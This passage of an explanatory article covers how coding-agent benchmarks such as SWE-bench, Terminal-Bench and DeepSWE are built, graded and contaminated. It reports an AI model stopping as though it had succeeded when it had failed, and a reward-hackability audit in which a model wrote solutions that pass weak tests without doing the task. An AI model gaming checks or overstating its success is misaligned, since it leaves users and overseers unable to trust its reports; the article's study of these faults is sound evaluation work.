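# Benchmarks of AI coding agents and how to read their scores

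## What a coding-agent score measures

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code until it ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are examples. Their makers and outside testers compare them on benchmarks. Each benchmark has a task suite, which is a fixed set of programming tasks, and a verifier, which is the tests, rubric or judge that determines whether an attempt succeeded. The usual headline number is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the verifier accepts the agent's attempt. An agent that resolves 400 out of 500 tasks scores 80%.

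A coding-agent score always measures a larger system than the language model, because a model cannot open a file on its own. The score also depends on the conditions somebody chose for the test, but people tend to quote it as if it described the model alone.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is its harness, or scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

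Claude Code works in the same loop of reading, acting and observing. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of the request "fix the failing tests", for which Claude Code might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the source files involved, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Every round adds to the prompt, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Some jobs take hundreds of tool calls, so the harness also has to shorten the record. Codex replaces the history with a condensed version once it passes a set length. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that the summary can omit detailed instructions from early in a session.

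### Model, harness, environment and permissions

Terminal-Bench is a suite of tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line. A tester has to make several choices before getting a score. In Terminal-Bench's instructions, the example command for starting a run specifies version 4.1.0 of the benchmark, a cloud service called Modal to host the environment, Claude Code as the harness and Claude Sonnet 5 as the model.

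Changing the harness alone can move a score as far as a new generation of model does. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine harnesses that ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, with success rates from 58.0% to 79.8%. (They work at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, but the figures come from the public leaderboard.)

The environment is the machine that the agent works on, including its software, memory, time limit and network access. Faults in the environment count against the agent. Engineers at Anthropic looked through the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed on one benchmark and found some where the model had behaved correctly but the environment had been set up incorrectly.

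Permissions determine which actions the agent may take without asking a person. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before editing files or running shell commands. At the other extreme, Docker's sandbox for Claude Code starts the agent with the flag "dangerously-skip-permissions" by default. The sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting the rest of the machine. The Terminal-Bench command includes no permissions setting.

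A score therefore belongs to one exact combination of model, harness and settings, called an agent variant. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, applies this rule to every row of the ranking governed by its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, so the same model at two levels of reasoning effort gets two rows.

### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the project's repository (its code and the history of that code), and the maintainers merge the change if they accept it. Each SWE-bench task restores the repository to its state just before such a merge.

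OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a small task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. The agent receives the SymPy repository at a commit (a saved snapshot) from before the developers' fix, ready to run inside a container that serves as the sandbox. It also receives the text of the issue, a few lines long. A user called the function `kernS` on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and Python stopped with an error because the function used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value.

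The agent sees neither the developers' fix nor the tests that will grade its work. Inside the container, it can read, write or delete any file and run any command. Testers do add a few rules, though. Anthropic's setup gave the model no internet access. The research group Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests because, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains, the hidden tests rely on the existing names and data structures, so even a sensible renaming would count as a failure.

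Anthropic published the log of a typical attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a task whose issue also explained how to trigger the bug. The model looked over the repository, wrote a short script that reproduced the error, ran it, changed the source code and ran the script again. It stopped after 12 steps. On the SymPy task, an agent following the same routine would call `kernS` on the user's expression, find the path through the code on which `kern` never gets a value, and fix it.

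When the agent stops, its edits become a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The benchmark's software applies the patch to the original snapshot and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. In the SymPy task, the developers had added a check that `kernS` turns the user's text into the right algebraic expression.
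- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the developers' fix. They reveal whether the patch has broken something that used to work. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of them.

The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) also uses this rule. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one existing feature therefore gets the same score as no patch.

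Jimenez and colleagues describe a plausible mistake that the tests caught. A user of Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, reported that one section came out in the wrong format when a certain setting was on. Their model SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the error.

An agent gets no warning before it submits work that will fail. The loop ends when the model judges that it is done, and the verifier checks the work separately afterwards. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped as though it had succeeded when it had failed the task.

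### From single functions to simulated workplaces

Before 2023, coding benchmarks usually tested whether a model could write a single function. HumanEval, the standard test from 2021, consisted mostly of self-contained problems that take a few lines of code to solve. SWE-bench instead gives the model a whole repository, with an average of 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The developers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

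In the first results, from October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. A search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote a patch from them, so it was not yet working as an agent. According to SWE-bench's website, the team's next system, SWE-agent, put a model in a loop with tools and resolved 12.47%.

In August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had judged clear and solvable. By January 2025 an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% on it. A year later, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reported that the best models scored above 80%, and OpenAI has since dropped Verified in favour of the harder SWE-bench Pro.

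Meanwhile, testers were making the tasks larger. Terminal-Bench tasks are complete technical jobs, such as building the Linux operating system's kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer as a move towards long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps. A suite called Frontier-SWE goes further in that direction. Other benchmarks simulate workplaces where the agent has to deal with people. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which don't test programming, the agent handles customer support for a shop or bookings for an airline while a second model plays the customer.

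Benchmark suites now go out of date within months. Artificial Analysis started its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and questions about how repositories work. By November the index had reached version 2.1. FrontierCode, which grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it, had replaced the SWE-bench Pro tasks, Terminal-Bench had moved to version 4.1, and the repository questions had new grading rules. Index scores from May and November are therefore not comparable.

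### Capability score and readiness

A capability score is how often an agent variant succeeds on a task suite under the suite's conditions. Readiness is whether someone can give that variant a particular kind of work, with particular permissions and supervision, and accept the consequences when it fails. A variant with the same score on a given suite can be ready for one job but not another.

Suppose an online shop is considering a variant that resolves 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The variant is plausibly ready to draft bug fixes that a developer will read before merging. A bad draft wastes some of the developer's time, and the shop may well accept one in five. The variant is plainly not ready to reorganise the live customer database overnight with nobody watching, because a single bad attempt can destroy orders. Claude Code can undo its own file edits, but its checkpoints do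 not cover databases or deployments. The instructions may also leave out something vital. For example, a column that no code in the repository uses may still feed a monthly report that only the accounts department knows about.

The shop might not see 80% on its own bugs either. Gorinova and colleagues contrast headline scores above 70% on Verified with research on 456,000 pull requests that coding agents opened in 61,000 repositories, where acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and maintainers reject changes for many reasons besides faulty code. It is a reason to expect less than the headline score, but the shop can't use it to estimate how much less.

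### The conditions that a standard task fixes

The SymPy task and the database job differ in several ways at once. A standard task holds five conditions fixed. Testers can relax each of them, which usually changes the score.

- The request is clear. The SymPy issue names the function, the input and the error. A task from the library scikit-learn shows the alternative. Its issue pointed out that a function ignored one of its parameters, and the user asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a deprecation warning in exact words, which the developers had settled on in a discussion that the agent could not see.
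- One agent does all the work. Gorinova and colleagues built a system in which one agent splits a feature into smaller issues, other agents write the code, and still others review it. A score for such a system also depends on how well the agents divide the work and hand it over.
- The agent has full permission inside the sandbox. A tester can instead make some actions wait for approval, or leave a necessary fact with a person whom the agent has to ask. Codex can end its turn with a question to the user, but SWE-bench has no user to answer it.
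- An automatic check decides the result. Human reviewers apply wider standards, such as whether new code fits the design of the project. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study in which many patches that had passed the tests would not have got through ordinary review by a maintainer.
- Nothing happens afterwards. Once the tests have run, nobody has to maintain the patch and no customer depends on it. A tester could have the agent build on its own earlier changes, or count how often developers later revert them. Such evidence takes days or weeks to arrive, and it is hard to trace to a single change.

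OpenAI's work on SWE-bench gives a rough idea of how much clear requests and fair tests can affect a score. Its reviewers filtered out 68.3% of the tasks they examined, mostly for vague issues or for tests that might reject valid solutions. GPT-4o, using the Agentless harness, scored 16% on the original suite and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the filtered version, in August 2024. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but average scores across the harnesses OpenAI tried also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

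## How the tasks are chosen

As GPT-4o's two scores show, a score depends a good deal on which tasks are chosen. Most suites get their tasks from one of four sources: the history of public code, engineers who write tasks for the benchmark, recorded sessions with a coding product, or private code licensed from companies.

### Fixes from public repositories

Mining public repositories for tasks takes little work because each one already holds problems, solutions and tests, but the method favours changes that come with all three. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a rule accepting only merged changes with new tests selects for small, isolated bugs. OpenAI's reviewers then removed issues with an unclear scope, and judged that an engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the remaining tasks within an hour. Nearly half of the tasks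 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and half date from 2020 or earlier. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small repairs to famous Python projects.

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI companies, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) left out tasks that needed edits of ten lines or fewer and capped the number of tasks from any one repository. They also bought 18 private repositories from startups. Commit messages often make poor instructions, so people rewrote each request and added a list of requirements that match the tests. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a fallback data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements name the files to change and the function to write, which is more detail than most developers get.

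### Tasks written for the purpose

DeepSWE comes from a startup called Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, its authors wrote every task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. One task, quoted in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to add an optional step size for slicing lists and strings in the ABS language. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that DeepSWE's requests are less than half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but its solutions add about 5.5 times as much code. GPT-5.5 led at that point with 70%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, compared with 39% on SWE-bench Pro.

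That spread had narrowed by October 2026, when four models from four companies scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE version 1.1. DeepSWE made up a third of version 1.5 of the Coding Agent Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, but version 2.1 does not include it.

The October figures come from a 2026 paper by Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues at Toptal, a network of freelance engineers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* offers its own suite as a replacement. For each task, an engineer picks a project they know well and writes a ticket that states what the change should achieve but not how. Once a reviewer approves the draft, the engineer builds a reference solution and runs Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. Engineers may use AI to set up the environment but not to think of the task or solve it. Thirty-nine engineers took part, and the final 100 tasks come from 17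 of them.

In runs from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 40.0%. Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored between 32% and 34%. These figures include partial credit, so they are not resolve rates. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs earned full marks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been level with the leaders on DeepSWE, although the two suites also differ in harness and grading.

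Vrdoljak and colleagues also estimated that, within their own method, a different but equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move a model's score by 3.3 to 5.5 points in either direction. Running the agents again on the same tasks would move it by less than two points.

### Recorded sessions and private code

Cursor builds its internal suite, CursorBench, mainly from its own engineers' work. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task and the committed code becomes the reference solution. This produces the short, vague requests that people really type. It probably also favours work that agents can do, because a request that produced no committed code cannot become a task.

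Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) takes its tasks from production code that the company licensed from other firms. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others need a quote from an outside tax service for the buyer's address, and some customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to find out how the existing code represents these rules and fix the billing.

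In September 2026, eight pairs of model and harness each attempted every Real-SWE task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex came second with 33.8%. The suite has only ten tasks, so each pair made 80 attempts, and the gap between first and second place is four attempts.

| Suite | Source of tasks | Tasks | Languages | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
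| SWE-bench Verified | Merged fixes from 12 public projects | 500 | Python | 5 lines on average for the easiest 39% of tasks, 14 for the next 52% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Merged changes from 23 public and 18 private projects | 1,865, of which 731 are public | Mainly Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go | Mean of 107 lines in 4 files |
| DeepSWE | New tasks in 91 public projects | 113 | Five, without C++ or Java | Mean of 668 added lines in 7 files |
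| ExpertCrowd-SWE | New tasks, nearly all in public projects | 100, of which 24 are public | 11 | Median of 471 lines in 4 or 5 files |
| CursorBench | Sessions recorded at Cursor | Not given | Not given | More lines than SWE-bench Pro |
| Real-SWE | Licensed company code | 10 | TypeScript, Go and Python, among others | Many files in some tasks |

### From 6,627 candidates to 82 tasks

Most benchmark makers discard more than half of the tasks they find. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is a suite of 82 difficult tasks, 39% of them in software engineering, and its makers have published each stage of the selection.

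1. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 existing benchmarks and converted them to one format.
2. A difficulty filter used three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted a task three times in its own company's harness and three times in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model. A task stayed if at most 6 of these 18 trials succeeded. That left 1,311 tasks.
3. Gemini 3 Flash audited the survivors with access to the instructions, tests, reference solutions and trial logs. It rejected tasks whose tests demanded something that the instructions never mentioned, and tasks that were hard only for clerical reasons, such as an unstated file format. That left 307.
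4. Fourteen reviewers checked the tasks again, and a panel of three chose 100 with a good spread of subjects.
5. Reviewers repaired faulty tasks, reran the models and dropped whatever they could not fix. That left 82.

The audits are necessary because a task that no agent solves may be impossible. In one task from the GAIA2 benchmark, the simulation never produced the events that the agent needed, so every attempt ran out of time. Reviewers found that about a third of the hardest candidate tasks were broken, and selecting for difficulty alone would have raised the share of broken tasks.

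GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best result on Harbor-Index, solving 21 of the 82 tasks (25.6%). A low score was close to guaranteed, because Harbor-Index excludes every task that slightly older models solved more than a third of the time. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 fails at three-quarters of technical work.

In an invented example of the effect, four equally capable models, A, B, C and D, each solve 400 of 800 tasks. Each model either always solves a given task or never does, and its successes are independent of the others'. The testers filter the tasks with A, B and C under the Harbor-Index rule, so each of those models that can solve a task adds six successes.

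| Models among A, B and C that solve the task | Tasks | Successes in 18 trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | Kept |
| One | 300 | 6 | Kept |
| Two | 300 | 12 | Dropped |
| All three | 100 | 18 | Dropped |

A solves 100 of the 400 remaining tasks, so its score has fallen from 50% to 25%, as have B's and C's. D was not used to filter the tasks, so it still solves half of those that remain and now looks twice as good as the other three, although all four are equally capable. Real models tend to solve the same tasks, so in practice D's score would also fall and the gap would be smaller.

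Gemini 3.1 was used to filter Harbor-Index's tasks and was then ranked on them, whereas GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are successors to the models used in the filter. Gemini 3.1 scored 12.2% in its own harness, about half of GPT-5.5's score. The filter may explain some of that gap, but we can't tell how much from the published scores. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose their final tasks for being difficult for frontier models, so their percentages depend on that choice too.

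For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed tasks that every model of the latest generation solved five times out of five. If it removed 20 of 100 tasks this way, a model that had solved 80 would now solve 60 of the remaining 80, and its score would fall from 80% to 75%. Every model would lose the same 20 successes, so their order would stay the same and the gaps between their percentage scores would widen.

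A new task set can move a score much further than that. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% on Cursor's CursorBench 3.2 at its highest effort setting. In December, Cursor listed it at 40.9% on version 4.1, which has longer problems but also gives agents more time.

### Contamination

A model can also score well because its training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions, a problem called contamination. Mined tasks are especially prone to it because the issue, the fix and the discussion are all on the public web.

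OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) contains the best-known evidence that models may have seen benchmark tasks during training. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

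OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to try different prompts. One judge model rated how much new detail the questioned models produced, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the developers' fix or the exact wording of the issue. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and produced the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

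OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Other detection methods also have limits. *BenchChecker* (2026) lists several methods, including measuring the probability a model assigns to the original text, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) objects that most commercial models do not expose these probabilities. Researchers have also asked models to name the file that needs fixing from the issue alone. The models were right up to 76% of the time on Verified and up to 53% of the time on outside projects, so a model can often guess the file without any memory of the task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) finds little overlap between agents' successful patches and the reference patches, which makes copying unlikely but does not rule out contamination.

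Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring it. They gave agents disguised copies of the Verified repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. A Django class named `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. On 300 tasks with strong signs of leakage, the agents' scores fell by between 6.0 points (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) and 14.4 points (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue had almost no effect.

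Misleading names might make a task harder for anyone, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in itself, but the evidence is weak because the numbers are small. If the model had lost about a quarter of its successes, as it did on Verified, the difference would have been only four or five tasks. Familiarity can also help legitimately, since a developer who knows Django finds the right file faster. The 6 to 14 points are best read as the value of knowing the project, which includes remembering fixes.

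### Defences and their cost in openness

The most direct defence is to keep the tasks private. SWE-bench Pro holds back 858 tasks in addition to the 276 from startups, and ExpertCrowd-SWE holds back 76 of its 100. But outsiders cannot check private tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI could audit them only because they were public. With a private suite, the reader has to trust the owner, who may also be a competitor, as Cursor is when it ranks its own Composer model on CursorBench.

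Private tasks can also leak into training data. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, and that the effect on the model's score was unclear.

Scores on private code tend to be lower, but the reason is hard to isolate. In 2025, GPT-5 resolved 15.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks taken from startups' private code. It resolved 41.8% of the public tasks, or 25.9% with a spending limit of $2 per task. The startup tasks may simply be harder.

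Deng and colleagues built the public part of SWE-bench Pro from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. This approach keeps the tasks public and seems to have helped a little. OpenAI found fewer and weaker signs that models had seen the tasks in training than it did on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Still, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and results on the public tasks alone cannot show how much of that rise came from skill.

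Testers can instead collect new tasks continually and use only those newer than the model. SWE-rebench, the source of the 110 tasks in the disguise experiment, works this way. Everything can be public, but each batch is useful only until a new generation of models has trained on it, and scores from different months are based on different tasks. Chen and colleagues add that the new tasks are few and cover a narrow range of issues.

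Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, so no fix existed beforehand for a model to memorise. This allowed it to publish all of DeepSWE, including the agents' logs. Published tasks can still enter training data later, and Vrdoljak and colleagues expect that their own public tasks eventually will.

Disguising the repositories lets the original suite stay open, since a tester can generate a new disguise for every run. The disguises need a lot of checking. Chen and colleagues reran the projects' tests after each change to the code, and reviewers inspected 100 examples of each kind of disguise. A model that has memorised the logic of a fix could still recognise the bug under its new names.

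Some developers remove suspect tasks from the score afterwards. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench. The adjusted score is probably fairer, but it covers a different set of tasks from another company's score on the full suite.

### What the suites leave out

Some of the gaps are clear from the tasks in each suite. DeepSWE has few refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, and SWE-bench Pro has little Java, C++ or Rust.

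Maintenance over months is harder to include in a benchmark. In March 2026 Jain wrote that each CursorBench task still fitted into a single session. Cursor has since added longer problems, including some about managing jobs, but these still don't replicate that kind of maintenance.

Benchmarks lack unclear goals largely because their makers want to grade fairly. A grader needs a right answer, and failing an agent is fair only if it could have known that answer. So the Harbor-Index auditors rejected ambiguous instructions, and Deng and colleagues wrote their lists of requirements. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the exact function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, so it doesn't measure how badly GPT-5 handles vague instructions.

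Newer suites give agents less help. The requests in FrontierCode are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, and the agent has to infer what the maintainer wants. Schmidt, whose team at Cursor runs CursorBench, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that real users rarely supply a well-defined problem with its constraints.

The suites include company-specific rules only if somebody has written them down. Real-SWE has the most company-specific material, including tax rules and simulated business tools, but its verifier can require only what is stated or reasonably discoverable. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbid tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the repository. Both restrictions would exclude a task that depended on the online shop's seemingly unused database column.

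## How an attempt is graded

A verifier grades each attempt using tests, a rubric or both. Most suites, including SWE-bench, use tests that are hidden from the agent. Terminal-Bench's tests check the final state of the machine instead of a patch, so the agent can use any method to reach that state. Tests are easy to rerun and nearly always give the same work the same grade, but like rubrics, they cover only what somebody thought to check.

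Some work has no output that a test could check. In SWE-Atlas-QnA, the agent answers 124 questions about how a repository works, and a language model judges each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the rubrics contain 1,306 criteria, or about ten per question. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, votes five times on each criterion, and an answer must meet every criterion to pass. The verdicts depend on how the criteria are worded, and Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of them to make the judge more consistent.

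Mixed schemes, such as FrontierCode's, run tests to check behaviour and use a judge for qualities such as readability.

### How grading errors change a score

A verifier can fail a correct attempt (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false acceptance). The false rejection rate is the share of correct attempts that fail, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts that pass.

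An agent's accepted attempts are therefore the correct ones that escape false rejection plus the wrong ones that benefit from false acceptance:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance rate

Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 5%. An agent that truly solves 300 tasks (60%) gets credit for 270 of them, plus 10 of the 200 it got wrong. Its score is 280 out of 500, or 56%. An agent that truly solves 400 tasks (80%) gets credit for 360 of them, plus 5 of the 100 it got wrong, for a score of 73%. The grading errors reduce the gap between the two agents from 20 points to 17.

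Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed rate = false acceptance rate + true rate × (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

With these error rates, the last bracket is 0.85, so the gaps between agents' scores shrink by 15% but their ranking stays the same. Scores run from 5% for an agent that gets everything wrong to 90% for a perfect one. The two kinds of error cancel out for an agent that actually solves a third of the tasks. Weaker agents score too high and stronger ones too low, so false rejections matter more as agents improve.

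The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for every agent, but they often differ. If a hidden test requires a function name that isn't in the issue, a model that has memorized the developers' fix is more likely to pass.

Researchers seldom know a verifier's error rates, because measuring them requires a set of attempts that someone has separately checked for correctness. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports such a test for one verifier, which accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.38%) and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones (1.50%). More often, people discover errors when they investigate a failure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 verifier defects that the researchers found in their own suite. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected, and the researchers had first blamed the model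 in 27 of the 28 cases.

### Correct work that fails

The best-known evidence of false rejections comes from two OpenAI audits. In February 2026 OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

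- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the solution. An issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for diagrams to take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the task didn't ask for. One SymPy task describes a single bug in the function `nthroot_mod`. The developers had fixed three problems in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three.
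- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the suite. Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of it was flawed. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, so the tests for those tasks can be passed but may be too easy. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

That recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

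- Investigator agents built on Codex explored each repository, ran tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the suite.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. This route judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

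In one of the broken tasks, the agent has to write table-of-contents entries as Markdown, a plain-text format. The instructions specify the exact spacing, and their examples put one space before the vertical bar that precedes "Chapter 1". The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate a score without the broken tasks. But a later repair of the suite supports OpenAI's estimate. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. (They work at Scale AI, which made the original suite, and at Reflection AI.) More than half of those 480 tasks had problems with the grading software or the environment. Unstated requirements, contradictions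 and insufficient tests account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the suite.

To check their repairs, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each task from the edited instructions alone. They kept an edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests required "Sample", but agents who followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the repair. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 638 of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4%).

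Terminal-Bench had similar faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but the verifier also required the database file to remain unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions had not mentioned. Repairing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left their ranking almost the same, as the formula would predict if the faults had affected every agent about equally.

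Terminal-Bench has since adopted version numbers that show the kind of repair. The first digit goes up when the tasks or the agent's environment change, and testers must then run the agents again. If only the verifiers change, the second digit goes up and testers can regrade the work they have saved. Artificial Analysis regraded its saved work when version 4.1 replaced 4.0.

### Wrong work that passes

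Tests can also check too little. One SWE-bench Pro task required a cache, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The hidden tests covered only what happened after an error, so a cache that never returned anything would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests because they had decided not to write new tests.

Weak tests remained after that repair. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write solutions that would pass the tests without doing the task. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Rajan counted a success only if the solution failed an extra check that the reference solution passed. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 6 of the 66 verifiers in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted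 a deliberately corrupted output.

Those results show how much the verifiers would let through if an agent tried to fool them. To find out how often ordinary attempts pass when they shouldn't, Rajan compared 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models with the reference solutions. 542 of the patches behaved differently from the reference on requirements stated in the instructions. Stricter reviews, all by language models, judged only 12 patches (0.9% of the 1,344) definitely wrong. The same kind of check on 142 passing attempts from Terminal-Bench 2 found four wrong (2.8%).

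Another method gives a far higher figure. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests from a task's instructions, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and runs them on attempts that have already passed. According to Rajan, it rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two studies used different models and attempts, but the definition of an error probably matters more. Rajan's 542 patches are 40% of the sample, close to TestJack's figure, and most were excluded only when reviewers asked whether the difference was really a mistake. At least about 1% of DeepSWE passes are wrong, and the true share could be much higher.

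These figures are also shares of the passing attempts, so they cannot go directly into the formula. In the 500-task example, 10 of the weaker agent's 280 passing attempts were wrong, or 3.6%, although the false acceptance rate was 5%.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

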